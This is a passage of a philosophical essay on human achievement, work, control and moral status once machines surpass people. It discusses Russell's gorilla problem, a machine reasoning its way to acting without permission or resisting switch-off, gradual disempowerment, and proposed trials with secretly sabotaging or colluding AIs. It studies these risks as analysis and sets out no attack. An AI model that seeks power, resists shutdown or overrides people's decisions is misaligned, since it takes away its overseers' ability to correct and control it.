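If a machine proves a theorem first, a mathematician who wanted to be first has failed, but one who wanted to find a proof herself can still succeed. This is some comfort, though people can't change what they care about just because a different aim would be safer.

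The obvious objection to Bradford's theory is that it makes too many things valuable. Washing all one's clothes on a washboard is difficult, so the theory counts it as an achievement, but nobody seems to have any reason to do it. Bradford replies that people do such things all the time, like baking bread and brewing beer when they could buy better, and that what they choose to do in their free time is a good guide to what they find worth doing for its own sake. She thinks most of us shouldn't use the washboard because we have more valuable and more pressing things to do. But if machines took care of everything pressing, that reason would weaken, and her theory would give people more reason to do their laundry by hand. Some readers will welcome this implication, and others will see it as a problem for the theory.

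### Achievement gaps

Even if machines' superiority doesn't make human achievements less valuable, it might make them rarer. Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* that this could happen at work. They name four things that affect how much of an achievement a piece of work is: how valuable the output is, how far it is due to the worker rather than luck, how much effort and time it took, and whether the worker did it voluntarily.

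Machines sometimes take over a whole job. Perhaps more often, they share the work with people, and how much credit the people can take depends on which part they do. At one car company, engineers design a car and machines build it. At another, an algorithm designs the most fuel-efficient car it can and people assemble it. The second company may make the better car, but its workers can take much less credit for it because they are following instructions. Danaher and Nyholm call this an achievement gap. AI ethicists more often discuss the reverse problem, in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame.

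The second company might choose its algorithm because it is cheap rather than because it is better than the engineers, so achievement gaps could become common even if humans remained the most intelligent beings.

It is also unclear how much the argument establishes. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) finds it ambiguous. The weak version claims that automation may produce some achievement gaps. This is easy to accept, but gaps in some jobs don't mean people achieve less overall. An engineer whose software now designs engines for her might use it to start a company she could never have run alone before. Nyholm himself told Analytics India Magazine that if most work becomes automated, people will look for achievement outside work.

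Karlan separates two worries that this view combines. AI might make things so easy that they no longer count as achievements, or it might leave people with no part in them. He thinks only the second is serious.

Karlan answers the worry about ease by arguing that people are nowhere near the limits of most skills. If an AI tutor helps everyone reach today's standard, the best will move on to something harder, much as today's gymnasts do vaults that would have astonished spectators in the 1940s. He also doubts that difficulty matters as much as Bradford thinks, and borrows an example from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji. A brother and sister in Elizabethan England are both gifted poets. He has time to develop his talent and becomes famous. She has to fit her writing around the housework and produces weaker poems. If difficulty makes an achievement more valuable, her poems gain value from the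 obstacles that kept her from writing better ones. Karlan thinks this is backward, because the sexist society wronged her by depriving her of the chance to achieve more.

The reply about human limits works well for Go players, who train with a program and then play without it. It works less well for a researcher whose AI can also do the harder work she would have moved on to. But then her problem is that the AI has replaced her, which is the worry Karlan accepts.

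Karlan's main example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shape a protein will fold into. Biologists used to need skill and ingenuity to do this, and Karlan sees no reason why the skill should be less worth having now. But universities paid people to develop it because biology needed the predictions. Once a program supplies them, predicting protein shapes becomes a game that people could play for its own sake, and universities will probably not pay anyone to play it. When biologists are no longer needed for this work, they also lose the salaries and the years of practice that made the achievement possible. Karlan also imagines a future science in which neural networks find patterns in hundreds of dimensions that no human can perceive. People might maintain the networks but could no longer take part in the discoveries.

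Money could make up for part of this loss. A government could give people an income so they could study protein folding by hand, and a few might take it up, but it couldn't make anyone need their results.

### Whether the end of needed work would be a loss overall

Lederman thinks meeting other people's needs is good in itself, unlike discovery. He calls this service, and he includes the work of bankers as well as nurses. The worry that machines could end it is about a century old. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the modern use of the word "robot", a factory manager promises that robots will soon free everybody from labor. His engineer, Alquist, replies that there was "something good in service".

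Lederman agrees with Alquist that people would lose something, but disagrees with pessimists who say the loss would outweigh all the gains. One current pessimist, writing in Compact, expects "boredom, idleness, and mere consumption" once machines solve all the problems. Lederman answers that these pessimists forget how bad most work is. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, who had quit his factory job in Sichuan and cycled to Tibet, praised doing very little in a post called "Lying Flat is Justice", which inspired a movement among overworked young Chinese people.

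His better argument is that needs are mostly bad for the people who have them. He thinks it is strangely narcissistic to lament the end of disease and suffering because it "deprives you of the chance to be a hero". Nobody would infect a village to give its nurses a purpose. Helping others may be valuable to the helper, but it can't be valuable enough to justify keeping people ill.

This answers the claim about overall loss for serious needs, but not for small ones, because a friend who wants dinner isn't suffering. Lederman discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that machines might even take over raising children. The argument is that a robot would never snap at a child, so a parent who insisted on doing the job less well would be selfish. Lederman is unsure. He thinks that when the needs are small, the value of helping one another might outweigh the benefit of a robot's better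 help. One could add that a child may want her father to read to her, not just to hear the story read well, and no robot can meet that want by reading better.

Lederman would still grieve for the loss of needed work, and he compares this to the changes in Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife's parents live. Its dialects have separate words for chestnuts boiled, dried and made into porridge, because people there once depended on them for food. One village has a "bread street" named for its chestnut trees. The young no longer speak the dialects, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. The old are sorry about this, but they don't want to go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. People can reasonably grieve for something they wouldn't bring back, so grief about the end of work doesn't show that the future would be worse.

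Lederman also fears, as the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter does, that machines' work could become as alien to us as ours is to a cockroach. He says that his own work is in "a little backwater of human thought", but he understands enough of what the leading figures do to feel part of a joint effort. He would lose that feeling if he couldn't understand the machines' work. Of the losses he describes, this one depends most directly on machines becoming far more intelligent than people. Cheap, merely competent machines could put an end to service, but people could still understand them. Even far more intelligent machines might be good at explaining their work, as a chatbot can already explain physics that most people would never have followed otherwise.

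### Four people who take pride in their work

Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, ask what would happen to people's self-esteem if machines took their jobs. A person with self-esteem takes pride in their attainments or advantages, while a person with self-respect insists on their rights and resents anyone who tries to exploit or degrade them. Someone who loses their job to a machine may therefore lose self-esteem but keep their self-respect. They describe four sources of pride in work, mostly through examples from other writers.

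A janitor is proud of supporting his family on his wages. Any job that paid enough would give him much the same pride. He would lose it if the state gave everyone a sufficient income, because his family would no longer depend on him.

Elena, the narrator of Elena Ferrante's novels, becomes a writer largely to impress her friend Lila. Her pride depends on the prestige of writing, which could fade if AI came to write better novels than people do. Cordasco and Véliz admit that readers might prefer a novel because a human wrote it, and there is some sign that they do. The Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* reports that in September 2026 a critically acclaimed novel lost its eligibility for a French literary prize amid accusations that AI had written much of it. Lawyers may be in a worse position than novelists, because a client wants to know how the court will rule. If an algorithm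 predicts this better than the lawyer, there is much less reason to admire the lawyer's skill.

Sherlock Holmes takes pride in solving problems, and begs for "the most abstruse cryptogram" when he is bored. His pride is safer, since a mountaineer still enjoys climbing to a summit she could reach by helicopter. But Cordasco and Véliz think he too would lose something if more intelligent beings existed, because he would no longer be uniquely suited to the work.

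Their last example is a radiologist who is proud of catching breast cancer early, partly because she wants fewer women to die of it. When an algorithm outperforms her, she loses the sense of belonging to a small group with a rare ability. She also finds that her patients would do better without her. If she cares about saving lives, she has reason to campaign for the algorithm that will replace her.

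Being surpassed hurts these people mainly because they lose work to whatever surpasses them. If the better diagnostic machine existed only in a distant galaxy, the radiologist's patients would need her as much as before. Only the part of Holmes's or Elena's pride that comes from being the best would suffer, and that part is somewhat vain.

### Jobs that exist only because a policy protects them

A government might try to save people's pride by keeping AI out of their jobs. Cordasco and Véliz consider two ways to do this. The government could let companies develop AI but stop them from using it where it threatens people's identity as workers, or it could join other governments in halting AI development altogether.

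They think a complete halt might preserve self-esteem, because nobody could be sure that AI would ever have done better. But they consider a halt unrealistic, given the rivalry between the United States and China, and think it would sacrifice too many benefits. They also doubt that work is worth so much protection, citing a 2017 Gallup poll in which about 85% of people did not feel engaged with their jobs.

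Banning AI only from certain jobs would be easier, but Cordasco and Véliz argue that it would fail. The janitor would know that a machine could clean better and that the state could provide for his family. He would keep his job as a favor, and might come to feel that he was living in a simulation. They compare such work to what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", which exist for no good purpose.

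The radiologist might protect her self-esteem by fooling herself. She could exaggerate the machine's mistakes, or decide that her patients would never accept a diagnosis without her sympathetic manner. Cordasco and Véliz argue that self-esteem is valuable in itself only if the beliefs behind it track the truth. It helps people hold themselves to standards, and it can't do that if they make up the results. To support their view, they use the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that can give people any experiences they like. Someone plugged in could feel that they were writing a great novel while lying motionless in a laboratory. Many people say they wouldn't plug in for life, which suggests that they want more than pleasant experiences. Bradford thinks real achievement is one of the main things they would miss.

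This is a good argument against the radiologist's self-deception, but it is much weaker in the janitor's case. A man in the experience machine believes he has won a tennis final that never took place, whereas the janitor really cleans the floor and knows exactly why he still has the job, so none of his beliefs is false. Cordasco and Véliz say that pride usually rests on a set of beliefs, such as that one's family needs the money. That is often true, but the janitor could also be proud of cleaning well, and he would still be cleaning well under the policy.

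Their claim that he would feel humiliated is a psychological prediction, and they support it with intuition rather than data. Real cases look mixed. Farmers in many rich countries stay in business because of subsidies and tariffs, although people could import the same food for less. Some may feel that they live on charity, but plenty seem proud of their farms.

The radiologist's case is the stronger one, even if she doesn't deceive herself. If the machine finds cancers that she misses, the policy that protects her job leaves some women undiagnosed, and she could hardly be proud of that. Protection seems to work worst in jobs where other people have most at stake, and those are often the jobs where people most want to feel needed. It might work reasonably well where a person does the job about as well as a machine.

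### An identity crisis, or too much to do

In May 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in The Free Press on how AI will change what it means to be human. Weiss (2025), introducing it the next day, said it was about "the most profound identity crisis humanity has ever faced". Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, carries an extract in the post *How will AI change what it means to be human?* (2025). Balwit used to pride herself on writing 2,000 good words an hour, and says "I was Claude pre-Claude." She still wrote better than the models, but far more slowly, and she expected that they would soon write better than she did. At home she sometimes took a hard question to Claude instead of her partner, whose brilliance was a large part of why they were together.

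Balwit's case combines several of the losses. She kept her job and her ability to write, but the tool she used at work made her speed worthless, and she lost the feeling of being "uniquely valuable". Her partner's position may be more troubling, because he is as brilliant as before but she has less reason to ask him things.

Cowen expects the crisis to affect people unequally. He told Fortune (2026) that people who take the initiative with AI will gain, including workers in the developing world and immigrants, and that successful professionals may lose. He also said that people who lose status suffer more than others enjoy gaining it, and that losing status hurts more than losing income. If he is right, redistributing status could make people less happy for a time, even if the total amount of status did not fall.

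Lederman also thinks his own class is especially exposed to this loss, because American professionals have made work central to who they are, much as his wife's family is attached to its mountains. He sympathizes with Lee Sedol's reasons for retiring, but he suspects they are both "out of date models" whose values a later culture will rightly revise. At the end of the essay, he still believes a world without needed work could be much better than ours, but his parents taught him to be proud of contributing to society, and he wouldn't know how to be proud of a life of games and family. He feels lucky to live before "fully automated sleds" do all the exploring.

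Cowen (2026) thinks people will have necessary work for a long time. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk he gave at Google DeepMind in July, he predicts that people will be "drenched in meaning", to the point of exhaustion, because they will have to rebuild every human institution around AI. He expects the change to take much more than a year or two, though less than the 40 years the United States took to distribute electricity well. He is already working harder than before, and he thinks an 18-year-old would have to work harder still to avoid falling behind.

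This is a useful correction to the idea that people will soon have nothing to do. But much of what Cowen calls meaning is drama and high stakes, and people can have plenty of both without feeling that their work is worth doing. A student who studies frantically to keep up with other students is busy, but that doesn't mean anyone needs her. Cowen also expects many people to gather data for AI or to be subjects in experiments. A volunteer in a drug trial is useful, but she is not achieving much in Bradford's sense, because she mainly contributes her body's response to the drug.

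Cowen says the rewards for being an intellectual like himself will fall because AI already knows more, and that charisma and appearing in person will count for more. Since GPT-4 came out, he has written less and made about two and a half times as many appearances. He admits he can't judge objectively whether the world should have more people like him. He also allows that in some very distant future people may have little to do but play the flute or pet a sheep. His disagreement with Lederman is therefore mostly about when human work will stop being needed, not about what that would mean.

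### Games and excellence

The philosopher Bernard Suits offered an answer for that distant future in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he imagined a utopia in which people play games because nothing else needs doing. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, wants to get the ball into the hole, but the rules forbid easier ways of doing it, such as dropping the ball in by hand. She accepts those rules because they make the game possible.

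The definition covers more than golf and chess. Lederman, who prefers the term "artificial projects", includes learning a piano piece or skiing the last stretch to the South Pole. A mathematician could turn her work into one by refusing to read a machine's proof until she had found her own. Games also fit Bradford's theory well, since their value lies in difficulty. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Cordasco and Véliz cite, adds that someone who plays a game for its own sake loves it for the same feature that makes it good.

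Jason Polak, a reader of Lederman's essay, objected that most people can't find real meaning unless they have to accomplish something beyond games, and that only sheltered academics would think otherwise. Lederman replied that academics may be worse than others at living without work, because they love their jobs. Another reader, Hyman Rosen, wrote that he had been retired for over four years and was happy with movies, books and video games. Retired people are a better test of life without work than hobbyists with jobs, but most can look back on years of being useful, and nobody has yet spent a whole life in Suits's utopia.

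Cordasco and Véliz think a life made up entirely of games might feel empty, because helping others may be people's most important source of self-esteem. They therefore recommend combining play with a "life of excellence", an idea they take from Aristotle. People with more free time could become better friends, parents and citizens. For example, they might sit in citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people debate public questions and make decisions.

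They caution that not everyone might get to live like this. AI might automate the interesting parts of work and leave people the dreary ones. Men in powerful positions might take up the life of play while women and minorities went on caring for everybody else. The machines' owners might not share what the machines produced.

Another difficulty with the proposal is that excellence of this kind depends on being useful. A good friend comforts someone who needs comfort. If a machine could do it better, the friend would seem to be in the radiologist's position. Cordasco and Véliz reply that an AI is unlikely to understand how painful a breakup can be, and that people want the company of someone who shares such experiences. This seems right about friendship, where people usually want a particular person and not the best available comforter.

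It is harder to say the same of citizens. If a machine could set a town's budget more wisely than an assembly of its residents, the residents could still meet and vote on their own budget as a kind of game. But most would probably stop coming once they learned that the town would use the machine's budget.

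## The view that control matters, not rank

A town that lets a machine set its budget is still in control if residents can reject the budget. If they can't, they have to live with whatever the machine decides about their schools and roads. Many of the computer scientists who worry most about AI are concerned about this loss of control and hardly at all about pride. Humanity's rank matters to them only because they doubt that people could stay in charge of something much more intelligent than themselves.

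### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known version of this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He calls it the gorilla problem. As Campanella (2024) tells the story in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by pure chance, around ten million years ago, to the lineage that led to humans. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but gorillas now survive only where people leave them enough forest. The argument has four steps:

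1. Humans decide what happens to other species.
2. They can do this because they are more intelligent.
3. Something more intelligent than humans could come to hold the same position over them.
4. So if humans lose first place, they endanger everything that their control protects.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. By that definition, humans have enormous power over gorillas and less over rats, which they have never got rid of. The species humans have the most power over tend to be large and slow to breed, as humans are, so this pattern offers humans no reassurance.

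Gorillas don't know that humans are more intelligent, but loggers and hunters still harm them. They would be no worse off if humans were twice as clever but lived on another planet. So in Russell's argument, humans' rank matters only as a means of keeping control. The people Turing imagined, who feel humbled by a machine but can still turn off its power, keep everything that Russell is trying to protect.

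The Next Web describes Russell's question as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" among much more intelligent machines. Supremacy and autonomy are different things. Switzerland is far from the most powerful country in the world, but it runs its own affairs. The argument therefore has to show that humans couldn't live beside more intelligent machines as Switzerland lives beside its larger neighbors. Russell would probably say that humans and gorillas are a better comparison, since no treaty or trade gives people a reason to respect what gorillas want.

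### Where human power comes from

"Intelligence" in the second step could mean what one brain can do or what people can do together. A person alone in a forest, without tools or training, does not control the gorillas.

The dates in Klotz's *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) suggest that cooperation matters a great deal. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. It took roughly 290,000 of those years to develop agriculture, and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. The population has grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion. Over the last 10,000 years, people had more knowledge to build on and cooperated in much larger groups, while individual brains did not improve nearly enough to explain the progress. Klotz counts this kind of cumulative learning as part of general intelligence, citing the work of Joseph Henrich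 and Michael Tomasello, so the disagreement is partly about how to define intelligence.

If human power comes largely from culture and cooperation, human institutions would have a big advantage over a single brilliant machine in a laboratory. But machines could have culture too. They learn from human writing, and their owners can copy them. Russell expects every general-purpose AI to have access to all the knowledge and skills of the human race. A million copies that shared what they learned would resemble a civilization more than a lone genius, even if none was more intelligent than a good engineer.

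Some kinds of intelligence also bring much less power than others. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, even for sequences of digits, and that this is "cold comfort" to them. His reply counters Kelly, but it also means that being outperformed can be harmless. Humans lost nothing by being worse at remembering digits, and a machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis gains no power over anyone. A machine that can plan for months, win people over or break into computers is more worrying, so those abilities matter more for control than the overall ranking does.

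Klotz instead questions whether general intelligence makes a species safe at all. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, animals with small bodies and flexible diets were more likely to survive, and paleontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped. The evidence from living animals is mixed. Birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates, but mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Humans also seem to be the only species that has developed the means to wipe itself out, through nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

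These comparisons are somewhat unfair. They compare horseshoe crabs, a group of related species, with *Homo sapiens*, a single species. Klotz also picks the longest-lasting groups and leaves out the countless unintelligent species that died out. No species with general intelligence existed during any of the great mass extinctions, and Klotz admits that such a species might have seen an asteroid coming.

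A species can last a long time without being in control. Horseshoe crabs outlived the dinosaurs, but people now catch them and take their blood to test medicines. Klotz accepts that humans dominate the planet, so the second step still holds. The paper is a stronger objection to the fourth step's assumption that human control keeps people safe, because people can use control to cause disasters as well as prevent them. For example, residents who keep the right to reject a machine's budget may replace it with a worse one.

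### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

Gorillas are in trouble because humans wanted their forests, but a machine might be far more intelligent than people and want nothing of theirs. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker says that stories about AI taking over "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, says machines won't have jealousy or an instinct for self-preservation unless people build them in. He also points out that clever people often serve less clever ones. For example, a government minister's staff scientists may all reason better than she does and still do what she asks.

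This is a good reply to the claim that brilliance makes people hungry for power, but temperament isn't the only reason the scientists obey. They need their salaries, the law is on the minister's side, and none of them could outwit the whole government. They are also far closer to her in intelligence than a human is to a gorilla. It is hard to think of a much less intelligent party that reliably directs a much more intelligent one. A baby can get adults to feed it, but it can't overrule their decisions about its care.

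Russell disagrees with Pinker and LeCun, and thinks a machine could seek power without any wish to dominate. If people tell a machine to calculate as many digits of pi as it can, it will calculate fewer if someone switches it off and more if it gets more computers. A machine intelligent enough to see this has a reason to stay on and acquire resources, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. The same is true of almost any other goal. Russell compares trying to switch off a superintelligent machine to trying to beat AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". He also doesn't expect greater intelligence to make a machine drop a harmful goal, just as becoming a better driver doesn't make a self-driving car refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

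The argument shows that most goals give a machine some reason to seek power, but that reason may be weak. A machine booking a restaurant table would gain very little from controlling a power station. Russell's argument concerns what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine optimizes a fixed objective that people have given it. Today's language models learn first from human writing and then from feedback, and it isn't clear that they pursue any objective in this way. His argument fits them better as companies train them to finish long tasks despite obstacles, since an attempt to stop a model is also an obstacle to finishing its task.

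Russell's remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want. If someone reaches for the off switch, such a machine has evidence that it is about to do something they wouldn't like, and therefore has a reason to let them. To see how this might work, suppose a machine thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan would be worth 10 to people and a 40% chance that it would cost them 20. It can go ahead, or it can let a person decide who always judges correctly and blocks bad plans:

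Going ahead: (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) = −2

Letting the person decide: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

The machine does better by letting the person decide. Now suppose it is 99% sure that the plan is good, and it knows that people misjudge such plans 5% of the time:

Going ahead: (0.99 × 10) − (0.01 × 20) = 9.7

Letting the person decide: (0.99 × 0.95 × 10) − (0.01 × 0.05 × 20) ≈ 9.4

A machine that cared only about results would now go ahead without permission. It has less reason to defer as it becomes surer of what people want and as its judgment becomes better than theirs. That might be acceptable if its confidence were justified, but people with worse judgment would have trouble telling whether it was. Russell's remedy is therefore most convincing for machines that still have a lot to learn from people.

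*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk. It found that disputes about existential risk come mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is much more pessimistic, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also thinks everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, much as a filter blocks spam.

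LeCun's assistant would have to be at least as smart as the AI it guards against. If that AI is smarter than the person it targets, the assistant is too, and that person has to be able to rely on the assistant. LeCun's solution therefore works only if people can direct machines more intelligent than they are, which Yampolskiy doubts.

### Losing control without hostile machines

Humans might lose control even if LeCun is right and no machine ever seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen while each AI does what its owner asks.

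Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. They think this is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI does the work instead, that pressure to serve people disappears. This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human officers may fall behind a rival that has automated its army.

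Amodei's worry that strikes would lose their force is one example. Kulveit and colleagues add others:

- **Taxes.** A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. Governments that live on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens, and so could governments that live on taxes from AI companies.
- **Soldiers and police.** Even a dictator needs people to enforce his orders, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces might never refuse.
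- **Ideas.** A movement that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. If AI systems could produce and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology would no longer need healthy human believers.

Some obvious remedies would move the problem elsewhere. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, so that people could keep buying things. But people would then depend on payments from a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Giving citizens more power over the government would help only if their opinions were still their own, and AI might increasingly shape those opinions.

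People in this future might be richer than they are now. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because machines outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

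In this account, machines need only be cheaper or more effective than people at most jobs, not more intelligent. This seriously amends the gorilla problem, since someone who watched only for superintelligence might miss the danger.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. It might not, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes or government restrictions on AI while people still had the power to resist. Governments also have reasons to listen to people besides depending on their work. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, and politicians court pensioners, who do little paid work. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and pensioners live in countries where most taxpayers and soldiers are human. These examples suggest that good institutions can outlast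 some of the conditions that produced them, but neither example comes close to full automation.

### Knowing better and the right to rule

If machines governed well, it might seem petty to object. Humans built nuclear weapons while they were in charge, and a wiser ruler might not have.

The political philosopher David Estlund considered the same reasoning about human experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008). The case for rule by the wise needs three claims: that political questions have better and worse answers, that some people know those answers better than others do, and that those people are therefore entitled to rule. Estlund grants the first two but rejects the third. A doctor may know what her neighbor should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to make him eat it. Estlund holds that political authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable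 people disagree about who the wise are.

This explains why someone could object to a machine government that ran everything competently and had simply never asked permission. But Estlund's point concerns right, and the gorilla problem concerns power. Humans never showed that they were entitled to the gorillas' forests before cutting them down. (Some people think that machines could deserve to inherit the future because they would matter more than humans, which is a separate argument.)

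Estlund also thinks knowledge matters, since part of his case for democracy is that it tends to make better decisions than choosing at random would. If machines made much better decisions than voters do, voters might reasonably hand many decisions over to them, and could do so without losing control. A man who asks his doctor for a diet and follows it still controls what he eats, because he can stop. He would lose control if he signed away the right to stop, or if he forgot how to cook and had no other way to get a meal.

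### What governments and evaluators said in late 2026

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says he wants the G20 group of major economies to adopt four guardrails when Britain chairs it in 2027. The first is that AI does what people want, and that they "can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Burnham said elected governments must shape AI's future, which is a claim about who has the right to decide, and he didn't appeal to human superiority.

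It is much harder to say whether anyone can meet that first condition. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their makers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards were good enough. They called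 the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light, since it drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, used much more of the company's private data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

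If models are safe mainly because their abilities are still limited, then humans' remaining lead over them helps protect human control. This protection is the instrumental value of rank in the gorilla problem, and it shrinks with each more capable model.

### How to tell whether people can direct more intelligent systems

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers haven't yet agreed on how to test whether more capable AI would try to weaken people's control or take over completely. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

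Researchers could learn more from trials in which the supervisors really are outmatched and somebody else knows the right answers. For example, people with no medical training might supervise an AI that planned treatments for simulated patients. The researchers would secretly instruct the AI to sabotage some of the plans, and specialists would check how many the supervisors caught. One good result wouldn't prove much, because a method that works on current models may fail on more capable ones. The supervisors would have to keep catching nearly all the sabotage as researchers repeated the trial with each new generation of AI. If supervisors got help from other AIs, as LeCun expects, some trials should use a helper that was secretly working with the saboteur.

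People also need to be able to stop a system once they notice a problem. To test this, researchers could interrupt AI agents at random during ordinary work, with no sign that it was a test. An agent under human control would stop even when it disagreed. The hardest cases would be those where the agent had good reason to think the interruption was a mistake, like the machine that was 99% sure of its plan.

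None of these trials would detect gradual disempowerment, because every AI could pass them while people lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Organizations could also run drills. For example, a hospital might switch off its AI for one week a year and have the staff manage without it. If the managers had to turn it back on early to keep patients alive, then however obedient the AI was, they would no longer have a real choice about using it.

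## Whether more intelligent beings would matter more than humans

Keeping control of machines would be harder to justify if they mattered more than people. A shepherd decides when his sheep breed and when they die, and most people accept this partly because they think sheep count for less than he does. Philosophers call this a difference in moral status, which is how much a being's interests count, for its own sake, in deciding what others may do to it. A rock has no moral status, and nearly everyone thinks a human has more than a sheep.

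If humans have more because they are more intelligent, they could lose their place to something more intelligent still. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, recalls Robert Nozick's version of the problem. If people claim the right to eat animals because they are smarter than the animals, they would have to let visitors from space eat people, provided the visitors were smarter than humans by the same margin. The general argument runs:

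1. Humans have higher moral status than other animals.
2. They have it because they are more intelligent.
3. If greater intelligence raises the status of humans, it would raise the status of anything else.
4. Machines could become as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above other animals.
5. So machines could have higher moral status than humans.

There are several ways to escape this conclusion or to live with it, and all of them cost something.

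### Counting every interest equally

The philosopher Peter Singer denies that being human gives anyone a higher moral status. He thinks equal interests count equally, so a pig's pain matters as much as an equally bad pain in a human, and an equally bad pain in a brilliant machine would matter no more.

The obvious drawback of accepting Singer's view is that people would have to change how they treat animals. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, points out that Americans slaughter billions of animals a year for the difference in pleasure between meals with and without meat, which he considers trivial. Many readers will see this as a reason to accept Singer's view rather than reject it.

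Counting interests equally can still lead to very unequal treatment. In a passage Bernard Williams quotes, Singer and Helga Kuhse say that killing a human is usually more serious than killing an animal because of "our superior mental powers", such as self-awareness and rationality. A machine with much greater mental powers might lose more by being destroyed than a person loses by dying. Suppose a power cut leaves only enough electricity for either a patient's ventilator or a machine that enjoys its life far more than any person could and has plans for the next thousand years. If the electricity should go to whichever would lose more without it, the machine gets it. In *A Theory of Justice*, the American political philosopher John Rawls (1999) saw this risk in any theory that aims to maximize total satisfaction, because it may give greater rights to those who can be satisfied more.

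If a machine did matter more than a human, it would be because it had more to enjoy and to hope for, not because it reasoned better. A mathematician reasons better than a toddler, but a toothache is no worse for the mathematician.

### A threshold that all persons meet

Allen Buchanan's *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) accepts that humans have a higher moral status but denies that more intelligence raises it further. This status depends on being a person, which roughly means being able to act for reasons and to answer to others for what one does. Above that threshold, "how well one reasons practically" makes no difference. Similarly, many countries let people vote at 18 but don't give them more votes as they get older.

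Rawls explained how people can be equal on the basis of abilities they have to different degrees. He called such a basis a "range property" and gave the example of being inside a circle. A point at the center is no more inside the circle than a point near the edge.

Rawls argues that people have equal basic rights because they are moral persons, meaning that they can have a plan of life and a sense of justice, at least to a minimum degree. Someone with an exceptional sense of justice may make a better judge, but has no greater basic rights. "Those who can give justice are owed justice," he writes. Rawls was discussing humans, but if a machine could give justice, the same reasoning would make it our equal, however intelligent it was.

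This fits how most people already think about one another, but it needs a reason for putting the threshold where it is. Rawls concedes that "none of this is literally argument", and that he has not set out premises from which his choice of property follows. A group of machines that could foresee the effects of their actions centuries ahead might set a higher threshold, which only beings with that ability meet. They could treat all those beings as equals and still leave humans out.

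### Testing the threshold against disability

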